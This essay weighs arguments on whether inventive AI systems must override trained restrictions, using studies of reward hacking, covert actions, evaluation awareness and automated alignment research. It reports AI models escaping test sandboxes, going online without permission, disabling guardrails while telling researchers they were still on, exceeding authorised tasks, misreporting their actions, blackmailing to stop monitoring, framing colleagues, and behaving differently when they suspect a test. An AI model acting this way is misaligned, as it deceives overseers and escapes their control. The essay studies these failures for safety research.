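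Soares concluded that the imitation of Alice would almost certainly be either dangerous or useless, and Karnofsky put Soares's confidence in this difficulty at about 85 percent. Soares traced that confidence to an imagined game. He describes a way the AI could go wrong after training, his opponent names a situation in the training data that would have corrected the flaw, and they repeat this with subtler flaws. Soares wins if his opponent has to invent exotic training data, and loses if he himself has to suppose that the AI learned something very unnatural. When he played both sides in his head, his own side kept winning. He acknowledged that the players invent everything and would struggle to agree on who had won, so the 85 percent mainly reflects the strength of his intuition.

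### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky thought useful research might need much less reflection than Soares supposed. He could imagine a system that did excellent work on alignment even though it was stupid in many ways and never seriously reconsidered its aims. Such a system would not need the long series of changes in thinking that Soares feared. Karnofsky suspected that this was their more important disagreement. He said that if he came to share Soares's view of research, he would find it much less plausible that the AI would keep avoiding harm.

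Karnofsky's other reply was that a realistic amount of training might be enough to make an AI reliably avoid plainly harmful acts, even if it did not understand what a good future looks like. A later reviewer of the exchange pointed out that he gave little argument for this. No alignment researcher in the training data built tiny robots and took over the world, but none of them could have. The reviewer added that many real people would abuse unlimited power, so even an accurate imitation of a human might not be safe. A less accurate imitation might not be useful, and there might be no level of accuracy that is both safe and useful. Still, the reviewer thought neither side had a decisive case.

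Karnofsky could imagine becoming perhaps 70 percent confident in Soares's view after much more thought. He held back partly because he had discussed related questions with several machine-learning researchers, including Paul Christiano. He believed they had understood Soares's intuition and rejected it, though he was not at all sure of that.

The difference between 70 and 85 percent matters because it crosses one of Karnofsky's thresholds. He had said that if his proposal had at least a 20 percent chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, humanity might get lucky with a more realistic method. If the chance was 10 percent or less, he would expect safety to require big advances. If we treat Soares's confidence as the chance that the proposal fails, 85 percent leaves a 15 percent chance of success, which is between the two thresholds. At 70 percent, the chance of success is 30 percent, which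 is high enough that humanity might get lucky. Karnofsky also named research results that he thought should change Soares's mind.

### Whether a great engineer must be able to scheme

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argues that there can't be "a genius engineer who isn't also a genius schemer". He thinks the machinery that forms the concepts for a radically new device can also form those needed for deception. Engineering problems are also about the real world, so an AI that solves them must know a lot about how to achieve goals there.

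Developers might try to find the part of the AI that handles deception and remove it. Ruthenis argues that a general mind could build a new part that does the same job in a different way, and tools designed to find the old part would not detect the new one. To prevent this, developers would have to stop the AI from forming new ways of thinking. Ruthenis sees generality as all-or-nothing, and on that view this restriction would make the AI useless for invention.

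The engineer's AI might regain an ability it had lost. Suppose its developers removed everything it knew about misleading people. To do its job, it still has to learn that a certain sensor reads low and that the operator speeds up the pump whenever the reading is high. From these two facts, it can work out that a false high reading would make the operator speed up the pump. It has then rediscovered a simple deception by predicting what a person will do with information.

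Ruthenis's claim is plausible for an AI that works closely with people, because it will usually need to make such predictions. The claim is less plausible for an AI that deals only with heat and flow, because its work doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. Ruthenis would reply that this AI could learn about beliefs if it had to. But being able to learn about people would not be enough to deceive the engineer for a year. The AI would also need to know what she checks, whom she talks to and what would make her suspicious.

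Even if Ruthenis is entirely right on this point, he has shown only that competence limits fail. To show that trained restrictions fail too, he argues that learned habits lose direct control over a general mind's decisions. In a simpler system, a tendency to protect humans might automatically block a harmful plan, but a general mind decides for itself when to rely on that tendency. He says it could extinguish the tendency "if the GI component were so inclined" (GI stands for general intelligence), but whether it would be so inclined is a separate question.

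### Being able and being disposed

Someone who reasons well about deception may still refuse to deceive. A fraud investigator has to think of ways to steal money that thieves have not tried, and she often has access to the accounts. If she is honest, she has the ability and opportunity to steal but not the inclination. Similarly, an AI could be able to depart from its restrictions, which would satisfy premise (5), and still never do so.

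Ruthenis can answer that inclinations change when a mind thinks about them. His example is a kind person who comes to endorse murder after considering it in a detached, utilitarian way. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes points out that people already alter some inborn drives, taking Ozempic because they dislike their hunger and Adderall because they dislike how their attention works. Reflection sometimes weakens a restriction, as in these examples, but it can also strengthen one, as when people stop eating meat after thinking about what they already believed about cruelty.

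A stronger answer is that an AI may face far more situations in which breaking a rule would help than any investigator does. Suppose it makes a million such decisions, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance that it breaks the rule. It is then almost certain to break the rule at least once. If the chance per decision is one in a billion, the risk of at least one violation is only about 0.1 percent. Real decisions are not independent, because an AI that refuses for a stable reason will tend to refuse every time, and an argument that convinces one copy to break the rule may convince the other copies too.

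An AI that cannot plan a deception does not need a reliable inclination against it. Once it gains the ability, its makers have to rely on its inclinations or on outside controls. Invention can therefore make restrictions more important without weakening them. Showing that invention also weakens them requires an argument about what the AI will want. Soares's account of instrumental goals and uncorrected flaws is a better attempt at this than premise (3).

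### Restrictions as goals

In premise (4), restrictions count as learned patterns, but a mind can use learned patterns in different ways. The engineer's AI draws straight channels out of habit, so it has good reason to stop once it finds that branching ones cool better. Its rule about the pump might be a habit too, but the AI might instead be trying to protect the test rig and to ask before taking risks with it. In that case, if it invents a way to test plates by vibration, it will consider whether the vibration could overload the rig. A more inventive AI would then apply the restriction to more situations, including some its developers never thought of.

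Ruthenis's description of general intelligence allows for an AI that invents and still keeps its restrictions. He says general intelligence can serve any goal, but every step of its reasoning needs some goal. An AI that drops the pump rule must therefore do so to get something else, such as a cooler plate. An AI that wants a cooler plate only if the rig stays safe has no reason to drop the rule. Ruthenis writes that the only hope is to make such an AI want not to be malign. He leaned towards giving humanity a better than even chance of survival, so he evidently does not think that invention makes restraint impossible, though he objects to relying on trained habits for it.

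It also matters whether the AI's goal is to obey a limit itself or to minimise violations by anyone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has worked at Anthropic, compares a good restriction to an honest person's refusal to lie. Such a person will not lie now even to prevent herself from telling five lies later. An AI that treated the pump's rated pressure this way would reject any plan of its own that exceeded it. If it instead tried to minimise how often anyone exceeded that pressure, it might lock the technicians out of the test room.

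However, an AI that is still searching hard for cooler plates may find a plan nearly as bad as the forbidden one that the rule does not cover. It might shake the rig to pieces at a permitted pressure, or wear the engineer down until she approves a higher one. The restriction would have to cover enough of these similar plans. Carlsmith considers this a real part of the problem, but he is not convinced that it is very hard.

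Developers also have to give the AI the right goal. During training, an AI that merely has the habit of watching the pressure gauge may behave exactly like one that wants to protect the rig. Ruthenis expects a general mind to form its goals by reflecting on its habits, much as people arrive at moral views by reflecting on their urges. He thinks the outcome is so unpredictable that even a very strong tendency to protect humans might not survive.

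Byrnes explores this with a story about a minor goddess called Ev, who designed humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted them to pass on their genes, so she gave them hunger, a taste for sweet food, pain when they got hurt and pleasure in sex. This worked well in Africa at the time. She left them alone until 2025, when she returned to find ice cream, video games and contraception. Humans still had the drives she gave them, but their inventions had created choices she never considered, and the same drives now led to different behaviour.

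According to Byrnes, humans changed their situation by generating ideas, selecting the ones that made sense or worked, and building further ideas on those. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper can come out a month later knowing more mathematics, without any new data. In January 2025, he thought that no publicly available AI did all three to any significant degree. An AI that did would keep producing situations unlike its training, and its restrictions would have to hold in all of them. They could fail even if the AI never used its inventiveness to override them.

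People disagree about whether Ev should be disappointed. Most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible, but humans have not died out, and most still want children. Ev also never checked on her creations or corrected them, whereas AI developers can monitor their systems, examine their internal workings and retrain them. A commenter added that language models receive much more detailed guidance than Ev's humans did, including court decisions and millions of stories about how people reacted to what others had done, which should help a model understand what people want. Byrnes replied that this did not address his main worry, whether the motivation to act on that understanding would last through such large changes.

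Optimists argue that good motivations might extend further than abilities. A person who does not know how to make a deadly new virus can still firmly oppose making one. If developers can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do, and the AI can ask people whenever it is unsure. This is a good answer to the claim that a restriction cannot cover new inventions. It works best when people would recognise the invention as harmful once the AI described it. If the AI's new concepts have no clear equivalent in human thought, the person it asks may not understand the question well enough to answer.

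Byrnes considers an AI that must use all its inventiveness to work out which protein would fold into a desired shape, without also using it to find strange new ways of satisfying its own drives. Soares thinks the first leads to the second, because invention requires an AI to think about its own thinking, and this leads it to rethink what it wants. Byrnes is not sure he agrees. He wants to know more about how such an AI would work and how it had learned to invent, and he judges the problem "neither fine-by-default nor doomed". That is a reasonable verdict on the step from (4) to (5), because whether inventiveness undermines a restriction or serves it depends on how the AI holds the restriction, which premise (4) does not specify.

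### Inventing without general agency

AlphaGo found move 37 even though it couldn't consider breaking a rule of Go, so premise (3) is false of at least some systems that find solutions beyond the human ones. Defenders of the premise can reply that people had already defined the game, its legal moves and what counts as winning. Soares and Karnofsky were discussing research in which nobody has defined the equivalents. They wanted AI that could have many new insights and challenge the field's existing approaches, and they expected much less from a program that completes lines of code.

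Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), examines a general form of Soares's view, which he calls "If science then scheming". On this view, any AI that does serious science at the level of the best humans will by default scheme to gain power. One argument is that such science requires an AI to plan toward distant goals. Another is that a sufficiently capable AI will start asking what it really wants, find that this differs from what humans want, and try to take control.

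Carlsmith replies that a field of research can have a distant goal without every contributor sharing it. An AI that tests whether a solder survives a coolant does not need to care what the company will sell in ten years. Developers can also reward an AI for steps that people approve of, rather than for their eventual results. He adds that the arguments for "If science then scheming" make strong predictions about which kinds of science an AI can do without scheming, so the arguments are wrong if AIs do the other kinds without scheming.

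He is more hopeful about research that people can test. When an AI proposes an experiment, people can often run it and see whether the prediction was right. When it proposes a new definition of a goal or an overall strategy for safety, they may only be able to think and argue about it, and philosophers have argued about some questions for centuries. An AI doing experimental work would therefore need less independence, because experimental results and human colleagues would correct it often. He also considers training an AI to imitate a top researcher, whom he calls Bob. Like Karnofsky, he does not know whether the AI would keep acting like Bob where people could no longer check its work, but he thinks experiments could help answer this.

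Byrnes doubts that such dependent systems would be useful enough. He accepts that better tools might make researchers about 50 percent more productive, but many people hope for a tenfold increase. If an AI takes over a third of a researcher's work without using any of her time, she finishes 1.5 times as fast. To finish ten times as fast, she has to hand over at least 90 percent. She would then have little time left to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, so the AI would have to do most of the judging. Byrnes thinks that only a more dangerous kind of AI could do that, and that researchers would need to solve much of the safety problem before relying on it.

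An AI can also mislead its users without overriding any restrictions. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider research agents that do not scheme. Alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. Agents could therefore make unnoticed errors and produce convincing but false evidence that a new AI is safe. This supports the pessimists' practical conclusion about handing such research to AI, but not the claim that a system must be free to break its restrictions to invent.

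### Minds that cannot change every part of themselves

In Ruthenis's own example, an AI has an overseer that deletes any routine for writing perfect Python programs. This shows that an AI can have a complete general faculty without controlling its whole mind. An overseer could delete plans for deception in the same way. Premise (3) might then be true of the faculty but false of the system that contains it. Similarly, a woman can understand exactly how she learned her first language and still be unable to stop understanding it when someone speaks.

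But a mind can sometimes act against a restriction without removing it. Someone terrified of flying can board a plane while still afraid. An AI that cannot edit its own weights might likewise reason its way past a trained reluctance. To prevent this, a restriction would have to control the AI's actions as well as its feelings about them, or whatever it has in place of feelings. Developers may also give an AI more access than necessary. Soares suspects that they will let AI systems experiment with changes to their own code and keep whatever works well.

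Overseeing an AI to catch deception would also be difficult. Ruthenis argues that simpler AI systems could not supervise a general mind because they could not keep up with its new ways of thinking. A general overseer could keep up, but its makers would first have to ensure that it was trustworthy. He therefore concludes that people must align a general mind themselves unless they already have an aligned one.

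For some restrictions, the circle is easy to escape, because enforcing a rule can take far less intelligence than finding a way around it. The company could fit the test rig with a relief valve that opens at the rated pressure. The valve responds only to pressure, so it works the same way however original the AI's plan is. No comparable device detects deception, and even the valve protects the rig only as long as the AI cannot persuade a technician to remove it.

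## What recent systems show about invention and trained restrictions

Premises (3) to (5) imply that as AI systems become more inventive, their inventiveness should make their trained restrictions hold less well in new situations. We can compare this prediction with real systems. The engineer could test it by giving two versions of her AI the same lessons about the pump but making only one good at inventing. She could then run both on an unfamiliar rig and count how often each exceeds the rated pressure. The argument would gain support if the inventive version broke the rule more often, even though its lessons were thorough and its training never rewarded breaking it.

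Counting violations alone could mislead the engineer, because the count leaves out failed attempts. Suppose an older AI tries to get round the pressure limit in 10 percent of tests, but only one attempt in ten succeeds. A newer AI tries in 5 percent of tests and succeeds in four attempts out of five. The engineer sees violations rise from 1 percent to 4 percent, although the newer AI tries to break the rule half as often. Much of the older AI's good record was due to a competence limit, since most of its attempts failed.

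### Karnofsky's proposed observation

In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky described a possible outcome that he thought should make Soares less confident that important research requires dangerous reflection. In this outcome, AI systems trained in roughly the ways familiar in 2023 would do some really useful alignment research, and humanity would still exist. At least some of these systems would still reason badly about fairly easy subjects or show little sign of reflecting on their goals.

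To count as really useful, an AI would have to be the top contributor to a paper about as impressive as the weaker ones on Karnofsky's list. The list included Redwood Research's study of how a small language model decides which name completes a sentence, and the Alignment Research Center's work on getting a model to reveal what it knows. The paper would also have to show that the AI could grapple with the alignment problem itself and get beyond what researchers already knew, without relying on a "weird trick".

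Karnofsky also said he would move towards Soares's view if AI systems were often the lead authors of results as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, yet produced nothing comparable in alignment. After the mathematical proofs of 2026, the first condition looks much closer to being met. Soares doubted that the signal would be clear in either direction, because he considers much of the alignment research that others find promising to be hopeless.

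### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a serious candidate for Karnofsky's observation. The paper's research agents, built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each had to reduce one kind of bad behaviour in a much smaller model. The ten kinds included deception, power seeking, inventing facts and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

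Four agents first surveyed the published research on the problem. Five others then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate program. The agents posted their results and code on a shared forum so they could build on each other's work. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions, and another copy of Claude checked their code for violations.

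The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If the untrained model scored b on a benchmark where 1 is perfect, and the trained model scored s, the method had closed a fraction (s − b)/(1 − b) of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. For example, a method that closed 40, 40 and 5 percent of the gap on three benchmarks would score

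(0.40 × 0.40 × 0.05)^(1/3) = 0.20,

although the ordinary average is 28 percent. A method that made no progress on one of them would score zero, so the agents could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

The agents found methods that reduced each of the ten failures. For each one, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always improved behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

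For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. People had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents revised theirs after every score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and random errors typically shifted each score by 2 points, the highest score would overstate that method's true performance by about 5 points on average. They also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

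This study does not meet Karnofsky's bar. People chose the ten failures, assembled the benchmarks and designed the whole procedure, so the agents never had to work out what to do in a situation nobody had defined. The agents' methods also stayed close to the existing literature. For sycophancy, 98 percent of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an idea developed from an earlier paper. But the human ideas were hardly more original. A language model judging novelty gave them 36 points for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' winning methods.

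When the researchers made the agents propose more unusual methods, the winners' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. In the simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better than the original on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

The results still count against a stronger form of Soares's view, that an AI cannot do any useful alignment research without becoming dangerous. Claude Opus 4.8 has probably had much more outcome-based training than Karnofsky had in mind. Karnofsky and Soares agreed that ambitious training of this kind was especially risky, so useful and apparently harmless work from such a model is, if anything, more surprising on Soares's view. But the agents had little opportunity for the reflection Soares fears, because each attempt began in a fresh session with only a file of notes from earlier attempts.

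The agents did sometimes try to get around the rules. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the researchers point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

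In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. It was allowed to create training data but not to devise new training methods. Within about 60 hours, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. All of this work had a measurable target, so it is a poor test for the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues warn about.

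### Training models not to act covertly

Other experiments directly test whether a trained restriction holds outside the situations where a model learned it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, reported trying to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid *covert actions*. These include deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. The models learned to consult written principles and reason about them before acting.

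The researchers then tested the models in 26 kinds of situation that differed from those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. A restriction can extend well beyond its training examples, at least in tests. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that restrictions attach only to narrow habits, but a much more inventive model might behave differently.

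The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Suppose the trained o3 always behaves well when it recognises a test, but acts covertly in 4 percent of the situations it takes to be real. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, its measured rate of covert action will be 0.4 percent, a tenth of its rate in real use. But the training would have achieved nothing only if o3 recognised about 97 percent of the tests and acted covertly in the rest as often as it did before training.

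Later work suggests this problem is widespread. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined represent tests and real use differently in at least some internal layers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that this can make safety claims based on benchmarks misleading.

A model can evidently respond to oversight without writing that it suspects a test, so its written reasoning may not reveal the change in behavior. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), an ordinary model raised the possibility of a test in 25 percent of monitored episodes of a sales task and 10 percent of unmonitored ones. On another benchmark, models that had been prepared to behave differently under oversight mentioned a test in at most 1 percent of episodes.

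Awareness of tests may sometimes make a model look worse than it is. In December 2026, OpenAI described its methods for measuring alignment and acknowledged that its stronger models notice signs that a situation is artificial. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, the company had also found that models which reasoned more about how they were being assessed obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. A model that suspects it is in a test may think the warning doesn't matter.

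### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Outcome-based training can weaken restrictions as well as strengthen them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks whose automatic tests had loopholes. The models learned *reward hacking*, getting the reward without doing the intended task. They then misbehaved in situations unrelated to programming, although they had never been rewarded for doing so. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage safety research.

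The researchers weakened the link by adding an instruction during training that presented the cheating as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The models still cheated, but the misbehaviour did not spread in the same way. A possible explanation is that a model that cheats against its makers' wishes learns to see itself as the kind of system that does bad things. Similarly, someone who bluffs at poker, where bluffing is allowed, doesn't usually become less honest with friends.

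Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* with an open model of 70 billion parameters. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that a correct solution would fail, and the model learned to cheat almost every time. It also became more willing to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, and to frame a colleague for a violation to expand its own role. It became no more willing to do either in training runs where it never learned to cheat. With an inoculation prompt, it cheated but scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

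The model learned to exploit the same loopholes with and without the prompt, so its new skill at cheating cannot alone explain why its other restrictions weakened. Something it learned about the meaning of its behaviour made the difference. Premise (3) does not explain why a sentence permitting the cheating should matter so much.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this understanding in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a way for developers to find and repair flaws. The model came to approve of cheating and defended that view when questioned and challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. For the engineer, this means an AI that explains the pump rule perfectly may still generalise it badly after further training.

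Two other attempts found weaker effects. In one, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute studied four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models readily learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour varied greatly between models and between tests. One model framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials but gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions only a few percent of the time. Inoculation prompts had no clear benefit in the one model the researchers tried them on.

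They also added short statements to the prompt of a model that had learned to cheat. Telling the model it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically did. But they tested only two models and small samples, and they are not confident in the effect.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used a wider variety of tasks and did not teach the models about loopholes beforehand. They designed one set of tasks so that no single form of cheating would work on all of them, but both models found one that did. The models also cheated more often on new kinds of task, but they showed almost no other misbehaviour when the researchers asked about their goals or gave them chances to sabotage and deceive.

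Here a system got round a limit in ways its makers had not foreseen, while its other restrictions held. This is nearly the opposite of what premises (3) to (5) predict. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive to cheat, because they often gave up after one idea in unfamiliar situations. Soares could therefore answer that these models were not inventive enough to test his argument.

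During part of the training, the researchers also told one model in the strongest terms never to cheat. It cheated less at first, but returned to its old rate because the training still rewarded cheating. A rule that training keeps contradicting can fail even in a model that isn't exceptionally intelligent.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies for this wider misbehaviour can hide it, so that it appears only in certain contexts. A model that passes the usual tests after inoculation prompting might still misbehave when a detail of the situation resembles its training.

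### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026, restrictions also failed in systems whose training was not deliberately flawed. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the company Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes in their own tests. It also reports that the AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

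In September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models contacted a public chatbot during training, without permission to go online. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. In October, *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* (Collins, 2026) reported that agents had disabled safeguards and then told researchers the safeguards were still on.

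On 28 September, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model went beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions, was more deceptive than its predecessor, and did not always report its actions accurately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing complex tasks.

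The argument predicts this pattern, which appeared in two closely related models from one company. But GPT-6.1 Astra differed from its predecessor in more than inventiveness, and at least three other factors could partly explain what happened.

### What could explain the failures

Badly arranged tests explain some of these cases. As part of the testing procedure in July, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards used in its released products. The company believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more thoroughly. Weak isolation explains how the agents could leave, but not why they did. Strong isolation stops an agent whatever its inclinations, so a test with weak isolation reveals more about its trained restrictions.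 Agents told to attack a practice target may also have misjudged where the exercise ended. That explanation is less convincing for GPT-6.1 Astra, which had trouble keeping to ordinary limits on its work.

Rewards for results better explain the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", a model's tendency to stop before finishing a difficult task. Saachi Jain, who heads the company's safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permissions. If training rewards agents for finishing a task, and asking for permission delays them, it will favour agents that don't ask. Such an agent needs persistence more than originality, because it can get around a restriction by trying every available option until one works.

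Part of this explanation supports Soares, who thinks research requires habits such as removing obstacles. His account therefore fits the events of 2026 better than premise (3) does. It would still matter whether developers could reward persistence that stays within a set of permissions and penalise persistence that goes beyond them.

The restrictions may also have been trained too weakly, in which case better training should repair them. OpenAI strengthened its alignment training after the July incident and says that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. But in outside testing, the AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The Next Web reports that Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. Astra is also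 better at such attacks, so part of the difference may reflect ability rather than inclination.

After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the security company Gray Swan compared how often leading models cheated to get a higher score in 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent. Two of Anthropic's strongest models cheated 4.1 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's faster, lighter models, cheated 62.8 percent of the time. Differences this large between companies suggest that training affects cheating more than capability alone does. But Gray Swan did not measure whether agents stayed within their permissions, and a model may cheat less when it recognises a test.

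Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report from 24 November in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that unreleased models were more capable than any released system and had become harder to control. Outsiders cannot check the companies' internal tests, or tell whether the models are harder to control because they are more inventive, more persistent or better able to act on inclinations that earlier models also had.

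In their experiments on cheating, Golechha and colleagues trained models from the same family at two sizes, which offers a limited check. When the prompt described the loopholes, the model with 32 billion parameters had a higher average rate of misalignment (6.4 percent) than the one with 7 billion (about 4 percent). When the models had instead learned about the loopholes from invented documents, the smaller model had the higher rate, at 10 and 12.8 percent in two runs, compared with about 6 percent in both runs for the larger one. Size is only a rough measure of inventiveness, but the way the models learned about cheating mattered at least as much.
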